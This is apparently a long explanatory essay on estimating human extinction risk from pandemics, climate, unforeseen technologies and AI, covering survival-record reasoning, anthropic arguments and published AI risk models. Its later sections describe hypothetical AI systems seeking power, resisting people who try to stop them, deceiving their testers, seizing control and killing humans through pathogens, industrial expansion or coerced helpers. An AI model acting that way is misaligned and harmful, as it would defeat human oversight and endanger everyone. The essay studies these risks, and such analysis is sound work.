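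A disease could kill almost everyone without causing extinction. If it killed 99.9% of the eight billion people alive, eight million would remain. To bring the population below 5,000, the tournament's threshold for extinction, it would have to kill more than 99.9999%. The deadliest strain of Ebola kills about 90% of those who catch it. Epidemics after Europeans arrived killed perhaps 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas but did not wipe them out.

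Natural outbreaks are a poor guide to what a designed pathogen might do. A germ that kills its hosts too quickly has fewer chances to spread, so evolution does not usually favour the deadliest possible germ. A person who wanted to kill everyone would be trying to make a deadly one, and might release more than one pathogen. But biology would still limit the designer, because changing one property of a virus often changes others. In 2012 Ron Fouchier's laboratory produced a strain of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air. H5N1 had killed around 60% of the people known to have caught it, yet none of the six ferrets that caught the new strain through the air died.

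There are also very few biological attacks to count. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War are the only known case in the twentieth century of a state killing people with disease on a large scale, and no terrorist group has done it. Many of the forecasters saw little reason for a state to try, since it cannot confine a disease to its enemies. The greater danger may come from people who want to kill indiscriminately. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which held near-apocalyptic beliefs, tried to make an anthrax weapon and later carried out attacks with nerve gas.

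In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk in several ways, using a survey of experts, estimates of how often accidents with dangerous pathogens might start a pandemic, and the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks. The last method assumes that attacks become rarer in a regular way as the death toll rises, and extends the curve to an attack that kills billions. There are no data near that end of the curve, so the estimate depends on the pattern continuing far beyond anything that has happened.

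Michael Aird (2020) compiled a database of such estimates. From their paper, he lists a 0.0000016% to 0.008% chance per year of an existential catastrophe from a global pandemic, or 0.00016% to 0.8% per century. The top of that range is 5,000 times the bottom. For biological warfare and terrorism, he lists 0.00019% per year, or about 0.02% per century. Aird had not read the paper properly and was not sure whether the pandemic range included accidents with engineered pathogens.

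Other authors disagree even more widely. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about one in 30 over a century. James Fodor, who wrote a direct reply to Ord, puts the chance of extinction from this cause at 0.0002%, less than a ten-thousandth of Ord's figure, though he asks readers not to take his number very seriously. Biological specialists in the 2022 tournament fell between the two, at about 1%.

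Fodor reached his figure by considering five steps. A pathogen that could kill everyone must be biologically possible, someone must become able to make it, and someone with that ability must decide to release it. Public health measures must then fail everywhere, and doctors must fail to find a treatment or vaccine in time. If each step has a one in two chance, given the steps before it, the total probability is about 3%, close to Ord's estimate. If each has a one in ten chance, the total is 0.001%. These chances are invented, but they show how estimates can end up so far apart, since a fivefold difference on each step changes the total by a factor of about 3,000.

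In December 2024 a group of leading biologists warned about "mirror bacteria", which might leave no human survivors. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, and all known life uses the same form of each. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms. The biologists argued that such bacteria would probably resist predators and get past the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and they called for a halt to research aimed at creating them. Scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 to discuss the danger.

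People in remote places might escape a disease that only people spread, but they would have much less protection from a bacterium that lived in the soil and also attacked their crops. The warning is therefore mainly a reason to raise estimates of the chance that such an event would kill everyone if it happened. The chance that it happens at all still depends on whether anyone builds the organism, and some of the scientists best placed to build it are among those who asked for the halt.

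### Climate change

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in its latest full assessment, judges that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the Earth by 2.5 to 4°C. Earlier assessments gave a wider range, so the most extreme outcomes now look less likely. Higher temperatures would still bring worse droughts, floods, heatwaves, famines and disease, and could kill a very large number of people.

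It is hard to see how climate change or the loss of other species would kill everyone. Warming takes decades, which gives people time to move or grow different crops, and it would not make every region uninhabitable at once. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill conclude that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. Ord gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century, the same as nuclear war. Researchers have also become more sceptical that the loss of other species would lead to human extinction, even though people depend on them for food and much else.

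Luke Kemp and colleagues think this confidence is premature. In 2022 they called the worst outcomes "dangerously unexplored". For example, thawing permafrost might release methane and cause further warming. One model also suggests that if carbon dioxide reached 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's level, some low clouds would break up, which alone would add another 8°C. The modellers stress how uncertain this is. Kemp's argument is a good reason to study extreme warming and to be less sure that the risk is small, but a lack of research doesn't show that the risk is large.

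Kemp and his co-authors also worry that climate change will make other dangers worse, and Ord partly agrees. By Aird's reading of an interview, Ord guessed that total existential risk over a century would be 0.1 to 1 percentage points lower without climate change. At the top of that range, the indirect effect of climate change would be ten times as large as the direct one.

### Technologies that nobody has built yet

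In 1930 nobody could have put nuclear weapons on a list of threats to humanity. Some authors therefore attribute a large part of the risk to inventions still to come. Ord puts the risk at 1 in 50 for "other" human-made threats, including nanotechnology, and at 1 in 30 for threats that nobody has foreseen. Together these make about 5.3%, which is more than half of the risk he attributes to humans without AI. Nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics together make 3.5%.

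The argument for a high figure is that people invented their most destructive technologies quite recently and are still inventing, with no obvious reason why nuclear weapons and engineered viruses should be the last. But the same progress produces vaccines, early warning systems and other defences. There is no record of how often a new technology turns out to be able to kill everyone, so an estimate of unforeseen risk is mostly an opinion about whether threats will grow faster than defences.

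Even when people name a future danger, they may choose the wrong one. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, the median participant gave weapons made with molecular nanotechnology a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, according to Aird's database. That was the same chance they gave superintelligent AI and five times the chance they gave nuclear war. Seven years later, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the risk of nanotechnology causing extinction or a collapse without recovery at 0.01% over a century. Nobody has built such weapons yet, and people now discuss them much less as an extinction risk, though they could still arrive before 2100.

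Physicists have almost entirely ruled out some speculative dangers. Before a particle collider opened in New York in 2000, critics asked whether it might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays have caused collisions at much higher energies for billions of years without any such result, which is strong evidence that the experiment was safe. There is no similar test for a weapon or organism that has never existed in nature.

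### From collapse to extinction

A disaster that leaves survivors could still lead to extinction later. Cities depend on food and power from far away, and if those supplies stopped, most of their inhabitants would soon have to leave or starve. The survivors would also be less able to cope with a second disaster. After a nuclear war, for example, the world might have no laboratories to develop a vaccine and no rocket to deflect an asteroid. Several of the Earth's mass extinctions seem to have happened when different stresses coincided. At the end of the Permian period, about 250 million years ago, the planet warmed while the oceans became more acidic and lost oxygen.

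Past disasters give some reason to think humanity could survive a global collapse. The Black Death killed up to half the population in parts of Europe, but civilisation there did not collapse. In sixteenth-century Mesoamerica, war and disease reduced the population by as much as 90%, and organised society continued, although under foreign rule. These cases are only a partial guide, because the survivors could still trade with other regions or receive people from them. After a global collapse, no region would be unaffected. However, a few thousand people with land and seed can survive without a global economy, and the species would end only if such groups died out in every habitable place.

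Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg describe three layers of defence against extinction. People can prevent a disaster, respond to it before it becomes global, or survive it and recover. Extinction requires all three to fail. If each layer independently had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 0.1%. A war that destroyed governments and food stores would weaken the second and third layers together, making that chance higher.

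Recovery matters even more to those concerned with existential catastrophe as well as extinction. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after such disasters, estimated in 2018 that the risk of full-scale nuclear war reduces humanity's long-term potential by about 0.29% a year. He based his estimate of the harm from a war on a survey he sent to 31 researchers, seven of whom replied, including himself. Sandberg adapted the model and got 0.051%. At these rates, the losses over a century would be about 25% and 5%, compared with the 0.1% chance of extinction in the nuclear illustration. Most of this difference comes from futures in which people survive the war but never rebuild what they lost.

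## What does humanity's survival so far show?

The estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and future inventions depend heavily on judgement, because none of these has ever caused human extinction. Humanity's survival so far is evidence about all three, and how strong that evidence is depends on how long people have lived with each danger.

### How a record of survival limits a risk

If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant p, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n. When n is large, this is very small unless p is very small too. If natural causes had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, our species would have had about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years, and it has lasted around 200,000.

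Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this reasoning in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to set an upper limit on the total yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, including unidentified ones. If the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had a one in ten chance of lasting 200,000 years. If it were 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. They concluded that the risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000.

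An annual extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 comes to about 0.1% over a century, and a risk of 1 in 870,000 comes to about 0.01%. Both are well below the 1% ceiling in *ARCHES*.

The "one in ten" is the chance of such a long record if the risk were that high, not the chance that the risk is that high, which also depends on what one believed before looking at the record. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors therefore checked their limits against other evidence. The highest fossil-based estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000 for a typical species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000, though our ancestors probably helped wipe out some of the other human species. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years.

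Very large volcanic eruptions evidently don't usually kill everyone, so they can happen more often than once in 87,000 years without contradicting the limit. By one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen every 17,000 years. The most severe of the past two million years was at Toba, in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it nearly ended humanity, though archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

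The limits apply only to dangers that have not grown. Air travel can now spread a natural disease that would once have died out locally, and a government might mistake a small asteroid strike for a nuclear attack. The old record still helps in judging claims about present risk. If natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions must have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it used to be.

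### Eighty years of nuclear weapons and a few years of AI

The same calculation gives much weaker limits for new dangers. The table shows, for each danger, the yearly risk that would have given humanity a one in ten chance of surviving it so far. The AI figure assumes that systems capable enough to pose an extinction risk have existed for three years.

| Danger | Years survived | Yearly risk | Same risk over a century |
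|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes, since the origin of *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |
| Natural causes, since the origin of *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% |
| Nuclear weapons | 80 | 2.8% | 94% |
| Capable AI | 3 | 54% | Almost 100% |

Eighty years of survival is some evidence against a yearly extinction risk of 3% or more from nuclear weapons, but nobody in this debate proposes a figure that high. The record does little to distinguish between the values people do propose. Humanity would have had a 92% chance of surviving the 80 years if the yearly risk were 0.1%, and a 45% chance if it were 1%, so the record favours the lower value by only about two to one. Near misses may add some evidence, if people can agree on how near they were.

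The AI record is even weaker evidence, because it covers only three years. Choosing an earlier starting date, so that it covered ten, would still only lower the upper limit on the risk from 54% to 21% a year. The formula also assumes that the risk is constant, but most people who worry about AI expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's, and three safe years with weaker systems are weak evidence about how safe those will be.

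### Laplace's rule

A survival bound picks out the risks that are too high to be plausible, but it does not give a best estimate. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule that does. It starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n years without the event, each value gets a weight of (1 − p)^n, the chance it gave to such a record. The weighted average of p is then the chance of the event next year:

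∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The result is the same as if one had added two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without.

After 80 years without a nuclear war, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of one in the next year at 1/(80 + 2), or about 1.2%. This estimate falls a little with each further year without a war, so the chance of a war in the next hundred years is 55%, rather than the 71% that a constant 1.2% a year would give. After three years of capable AI without a catastrophe, the same rule gives a 20% chance of one in the next year.

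These figures reflect how little we can learn from the record rather than how much danger we face, because the rule uses only the number of years. It would give a healthy three-year-old a 20% chance of dying within a year and an 80-year-old a 1.2% chance, although the 80-year-old is far more likely to die. It also gives the same 1.2% chance to a nuclear war next year and to a nuclear war next year that kills everyone, since neither has happened in the past 80 years. Yet the previous section gave strong reasons to think that very few nuclear wars would cause extinction. Some models put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 1% a year, but the similarity to 1.2% is a coincidence.

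The rule gives high estimates for short records because of its starting assumption. With no record, it gives a 50% chance for the first year, and a few years of survival can't move the estimate far from there. Stern similarly argues that, without relevant observations, people's estimates of extinction risk stay close to their initial beliefs. The starting assumption matters much less with a long record, and after 200,000 years of survival the rule gives a chance of about 1 in 200,000 for the next year.

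### The anthropic shadow

If a volcano had killed everyone 50,000 years ago, nobody would be here to know about it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) therefore argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that past frequencies understate the danger of events that could have wiped us out. They use "anthropic shadow" for the possible pasts we could not have observed because nobody would have survived them.

In their example, a Toba-like eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 planets like Earth, 50 would have no eruption, and people would survive on five of the other 50. People on only five of the 55 inhabited planets, or 9%, would find an eruption in their past. The true chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows with the deadliness of the event, and Ćirković and his co-authors would put no confidence in estimates from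 history for an event that nobody could survive.

They apply this to the cosmic-ray argument for the safety of particle colliders. In their view, the Earth's survival is no evidence that colliders are safe, since nobody would be around to notice if a cosmic ray had destroyed it. They accept that evidence from elsewhere avoids the problem, such as when astronomers look for asteroids directly instead of counting craters on Earth.

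Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues tested their limits against this objection. They assumed that humans need time to become able to study their past, and that the time needed varies by chance. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that survived to this stage would mostly have reached it quickly, so they would find a short history behind them, whereas ours is long. In the simplest model, correcting for this effect at most roughly doubles the limits. The correction can be much larger only if humans almost certainly could not have become observers sooner than they did. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues find that implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

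Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and denies that there is any bias to correct. To illustrate his point, suppose that people on a single planet find no eruption in the past million years. They want to know whether the chance of one was 50% or 10%, and an eruption would have left them a 10% chance of survival, as before.

| Chance of an eruption | Chance that people survive | Chance that survivors find no eruption | Both together |
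|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 91% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% | 90% |

The third column shows the anthropic shadow. Survivors would probably find a quiet past whether the risk was low or high, so the quiet past alone hardly favours the lower risk. But survival is also evidence for the lower risk, because it was more likely if the risk was low. Together, the two facts favour the lower risk by 90 to 50, the same ratio someone would get by ignoring the anthropic shadow. The factor of 5.5 is correct, but it describes what survivors would typically find if the chance were already known to be 50%.

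Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. She could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, but Jack, who lives on Earth, could not. Since they have the same facts about the Earth's history, Thomas thinks they should reach the same estimate. He makes the same criticism of Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), they argued that we can learn nothing about cosmic disasters from survival alone, and they built a more complicated limit from the date the Earth formed. Thomas shows that ordinary survival reasoning gives a stronger limit than theirs.

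This reply fails if we can't count our own existence as evidence. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay, tests that idea with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. He pulls the trigger, survives, and must play again with either gun. Players who keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who swap have about a 0.1% chance. A survivor therefore has good reason to keep his gun. He would have no such reason if surviving were not evidence that he had picked the safer one. This is a convincing reason to count survival as evidence.

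The essay does describe one case in which the anthropic shadow would still exist. There would have to be a very large number of inhabited planets, and we would have to think of ourselves as a random pick from only those observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as we do. Nobody has explained what "the same point" would mean for real planets, or why we should leave out all other observers.

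The dispute matters little for nuclear war because, as a commenter on *nuclear war anthropics* points out, many nuclear wars would leave survivors who could look back and count them. If a large war has a 0.5% chance of killing everyone, as in the earlier illustration, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues raises the estimated chance of war by less than 1%. The shadow would apply much more to AI that killed everyone, since nobody would be left to record it. But a three-year record contains so little information that it hardly matters whether the shadow distorts it.

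### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument is an attempt to estimate humanity's future from our place in the order of births. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. If 200 billion people will ever live, we are near the middle, which is unremarkable, but if 100 trillion will, we are among the first 0.1%, which looks like a strange coincidence. A person who reasons as if she were picked at random from everyone who ever lives should therefore shift her odds toward the smaller total, here by a factor of 500, and expect humanity to end sooner than she otherwise would. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends a version of this argument and puts the yearly risk of global catastrophe above 0.2%, or 18% over a century. Critics object that the result depends on who counts as "everyone": all humans, all intelligent beings, or only people who have heard of the argument. Others hold that our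 existence is itself evidence for a large total, since more people means more chances to be one of them, and that this cancels the effect, an objection *Apocalypse Now?* rejects.

Even if the doomsday argument is sound, it concerns how many people will ever live, not what will end humanity. Suppose AI and nuclear war seem equally likely to end humanity after 200 billion births. Our position in the order of human births is equally probable in both cases, so learning it leaves the two causes equally likely. The argument could favour one cause only if that cause would end humanity sooner, and it gives no information about which would.

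### Comparing people and AI on their records

The long record does help to compare natural risks with man-made ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 was more than four times their most cautious limit on the yearly natural risk. This suggests that people had become more dangerous to themselves than nature was, although it relies on Kennedy's guess, an assumed chance of extinction and the worst year of the Cold War.

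Humanity's survival so far cannot show whether people or AI pose the greater risk, because neither danger has a long record. Ord puts the risk over a century at 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war. If those figures are correct and the yearly risks are constant, humanity had a 99.6% chance of surviving 80 years of nuclear weapons and three of capable AI. If the two figures are swapped, the chance is 92%. Survival so far therefore favours Ord's order over the reverse by 1.08 to 1, which is almost no evidence, and it does so only because nuclear weapons have existed for longer than capable AI.

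## How is extinction by AI estimated without a precedent?

Capable AI is too new for its record to support an estimate, so people have used other methods. They have split the catastrophe into steps and guessed the chance of each, compared AI with things that might resemble it, and tried to work out in detail how an AI system could kill everyone.

### Six steps to losing control

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future to AI systems by 2070. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on existential risk.

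Carlsmith worries that almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers or influence. An AI that makes plans might therefore seek power even though nobody told it to, and it would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to stop it. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not actively resist the cleanup.

He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. His argument has six steps, and the probability of each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

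| By 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This leaves almost all of humanity permanently without power | 40% | 5.4% |
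| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was least sure about how hard it would be to make these systems safe. Developers train an AI by rewarding good behaviour, but they do not choose its goals directly or understand them well. Still, he expected tests to reveal many problems before release unless the AI was deceiving its testers, and he did not know how common such deception would be. He also thought a trillion dollars of damage, roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas, was far from the end of human control. People might respond to the early failures in time, just as several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents.

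The total is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. The next table shows the total if one of them is ten percentage points lower or higher.

| Step changed | Total if 10 points lower | Total if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Systems are possible | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Incentives are strong | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Safety is much harder | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Humanity loses power | 3.9% | 6.4% |
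| This is a catastrophe | 4.6% | 5.4% (at most 100%) |
| All six at once | 1.6% | 12.7% |

Changing any one of Carlsmith's steps by ten percentage points moves the total by no more than about a quarter. But if one person put every step ten points higher than he did and another put every step ten points lower, their totals would differ by a factor of nearly eight. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

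The AI researcher Rohin Shah reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he assigned his own probabilities to the six steps before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%. Ben Garfinkel puts the same risk at 0.4%, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, though he still thinks it deserves a major effort. Carlsmith himself had two doubts that are hard to express as a probability for any one step. His story describes a very specific future, and such stories usually turn out wrong. He also discusses it mostly with friends and colleagues, who tend to share his concern.

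### A much lower estimate

James Fodor used five steps to estimate the risk from engineered pathogens at 0.0002%, and four steps for AI. He gave a 50% chance that within a century someone builds an AI that can outperform people at essentially everything. He gave each of the other three steps a 10% chance: that the AI becomes able to take over, that it has a reason to, and that it either kills everyone or keeps control permanently in a way that ruins humanity's prospects.

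50% × 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.05%

This is about a hundredth of Carlsmith's original figure, although it covers a longer period. The two men nearly agree about whether powerful AI will arrive, so their estimates differ mainly because of the later steps. Fodor doubts that intelligence alone brings power. Hitler and Stalin rose by taking over existing institutions and by winning people's loyalty or frightening them, although neither was among the greatest minds of his generation. That might be difficult for a machine without a body. Fodor also thinks an AI might settle for results that are good enough, as people often do, and so would have little reason to take over. Even if it did take over, its aims could change later, so humanity might not stay in a bad position for ever.

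Fodor multiplied these figures as if the steps were roughly independent, which seems doubtful. An AI that could take control of the world from eight billion people could probably also keep it. If the last step had a 50% chance instead of 10%, his total would be 0.25%. Even his original figures make AI about 250 times as dangerous as engineered pathogens, so he agrees with Ord that AI is the larger of these two risks and disagrees mainly about how large they are.

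### Does multiplying steps give the wrong answer?

Some of Carlsmith's readers thought his method was bound to give a low number. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where he first shared the work, one reader pointed out that a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 means 95% confidence that it will not happen by then. He thought this was far too confident and suspected that Carlsmith had committed what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

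The fallacy can arise in several ways. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened, so they give the later ones too low a probability. They also hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so the total probability falls as they add steps. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and twelve give 7%. They may also overlook routes to the catastrophe that skip one of the steps.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, makes a related objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith's steps describe what must go wrong, but Lifland would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which can give a very different answer. For example, suppose researchers must find a way to make AI safe, every leading developer must use it, and governments must stop anyone else from building something unsafe. If each of these has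 a 70% chance, humanity has only a 34% chance of reaching safety. These invented numbers look as moderate as Carlsmith's, yet they leave a 66% chance of failure. Failing at one of these tasks might not be fatal, so this method can exaggerate the risk, just as Carlsmith's can understate it.

Carlsmith accepts that his product is a lower bound because it omits some cases, such as someone building a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and told his critics he did not think they made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%. He also tried the argument with three steps instead of six and again got about 5%, but this is a weak check because he was already used to his earlier numbers.

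Another reader had nearly the opposite complaint, that assigning probabilities lets weak premises through. A philosopher such as Bostrom examines one argument from many sides until he learns whether it holds. Someone estimating a chain of probabilities may instead give a confused or false premise 40% and continue, when they should have rejected the argument. Some of Carlsmith's premises are vague enough for this to be a real danger. For example, it is not clear how anyone would check whether safe systems had turned out "much harder" to build.

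A forecaster in the same discussion defended the method, saying that good forecasters do split questions into steps, although this one had never used more than about four. People tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and it helps to ask what else would have to happen first. Leaving the steps out of an estimate does not make them any more likely, as Carlsmith also points out. A reasonable estimate would probably keep the steps, treat the product of their probabilities as a lower bound, and include an explicit allowance for other routes.

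### What AI might resemble

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff looked for cases that could form a reference class for an AI much more capable than people. None fits well, and he calls the exercise rough.

| Compared with | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much cleverer species | Share of other species that die out because of it | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
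| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills eight billion people | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

From these he estimates a chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. The averages differ partly because there are several ways to combine the cases. For example, the ordinary average of the species figures is 6.7%, but the geometric mean, which gives small values more influence, is 0.5%.

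The high estimates rest mostly on an analogy with what humans did to other animals. Many large mammals died out soon after people reached their part of the world. Arguments about dangerous AI are usually about intelligence in general, so they should apply to clever animals too. But Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. He also notes that chimpanzees had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

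Freitas-Groff applies a variant of Laplace's rule to the record of earlier inventions, starting with half an imaginary catastrophe and half an imaginary success. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, the rule gives the next one a 0.5/(n + 1) chance of causing one. That is about 6% after seven inventions and about 0.6% after eighty, so the estimate depends on whether one counts broad kinds of invention or individual ones. It also depends on the starting assumption, because no invention has ever caused human extinction.

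Estimates based on asteroids and exploding stars are the lowest. These seem a poor comparison, because a hostile AI, unlike an asteroid, could change its plans when people try to stop it. Estimates based on existing AI systems are also weak. Freitas-Groff started from how often AI systems have caused "critical" incidents and extrapolated to the chance that one kills eight billion people, a step he calls tenuous. His geometric mean for this class, 0.14%, is higher than the largest value in it, so there must be a mistake.

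Freitas-Groff argues that comparisons are useful despite the common objection that each side will pick the one that suits it, because they show which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or a low number. He also used reference classes, including the share of land that humans use and the share of wealth held by governments and companies, to estimate that AI might come to control 5% to 60% of humanity's resources. A share of resources is not a probability, but on his figures AI is far more likely to end up with a great deal of power than to kill everyone.

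### Could an AI kill everyone if it tried?

In 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which Michael Vermeer and his colleagues considered three ways an AI might cause human extinction: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate). According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they found that causing extinction would be possible but extremely difficult.

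The researchers thought nuclear war was an unlikely route to extinction. About a billion people survive even in the pessimistic models, an obstacle an AI that launched every missile would share with a human government. They also thought climate change was unlikely to kill everyone. To make the whole planet uninhabitable, an AI would have to produce heat-trapping gases on an industrial scale and keep people from shutting down the factories.

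Pathogens worried them more. A disease spreads by itself, so an AI would need to control much less equipment. But even a very deadly disease would probably leave some people alive, and the AI would then have to find them or make sure they could not survive. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that people supposedly cannot learn from instructions. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Making a bomb is very different from making a contagious virus, but if they are right, an AI might need only a few helpers with little training.

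The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists what the AI would also need before any of the three scenarios began: an instruction to cause such harm, access to critical systems, and the power to make decisions. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem to him more real concerns than AI doom.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of such dangers, thinks that RAND's researchers made the task look harder than it would be. In Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, it argues that an AI that had already taken control would not need to hurry. It could order some people to make weapons for an invented reason, or make one part of the population kill another, as human rulers have done with simple technology. And it would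 have billions of years. This is a fair criticism of any scenario in which an AI has to kill everyone while governments are still able to fight back. It also means that the difficulty lies mainly in taking control, and that what happens afterwards depends on what the AI wants. (Billions of years are also of little relevance to the risk over the next century.)

### From takeover to extinction

Carlsmith's 5% is the chance that people permanently lose power, which some or all of them might survive. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of the people alive would die on average, and that there would be about a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years.

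Greenblatt gives three reasons why an AI might kill people. The most likely is industrial growth, which he gives a 15% chance of causing extinction. An AI indifferent to human survival could make the Earth uninhabitable by covering it with factories and power plants. He adds about 5% for killing that helps the AI gain or keep power, and about 4% for an AI that aims to kill people or change them beyond recognition.

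Greenblatt's figure is not higher because an AI that could go on to use the resources of other stars might lose less than a billionth of them by keeping humans alive. Even a faint preference for human survival could be enough. The AI might get this preference from its training, or it might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for having spared its makers. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have some such motive, and a 20% chance that a weak motive would fail to save people anyway, for example because rival AIs were racing to expand. Together, these give roughly a 70% chance that a weak motive is present and sufficient. He then lowers his estimate of the danger a little further, since some AIs might care about people a good deal.

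This estimate depends heavily on the 85%. One reader who accepted the reasoning put the chance that an AI would care at all at only 10% to 15%, because developers who managed to give an AI real concern for people would, in his view, probably have prevented the takeover. With his figure, extinction becomes the most likely result of a takeover. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects for another reason. He expects people to fight back rather than sit by while factories gradually make the planet uninhabitable. He therefore expects either fairly few deaths or extinction, and considers outcomes in between less likely.

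The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. The second figure includes deaths from causes other than a takeover, so the two figures together don't imply that he thinks nearly every takeover would kill most people.

Carlsmith's first five steps give a 5.4% chance that humanity loses power. Multiplying that by Greenblatt's guess of a 25% chance that extinction follows gives about 1.4%, compared with about 0.1% over a century in the illustration for nuclear war. The comparison is rough, because it mixes two people's guesses and some of the deaths from AI would come after 2100. Still, it shows that AI can rank above nuclear war on extinction alone, even if most takeovers leave survivors.

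### Near-certain doom, and AI as a normal technology

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would reject most of these percentages as far too low. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. Developers train AI systems rather than design them part by part, so they cannot choose what a system ends up wanting. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, a trained AI may want things only loosely related to what its trainers rewarded. Very few of its possible goals would be best served by keeping people alive, and people could not defeat something that thought much faster and better than they did.

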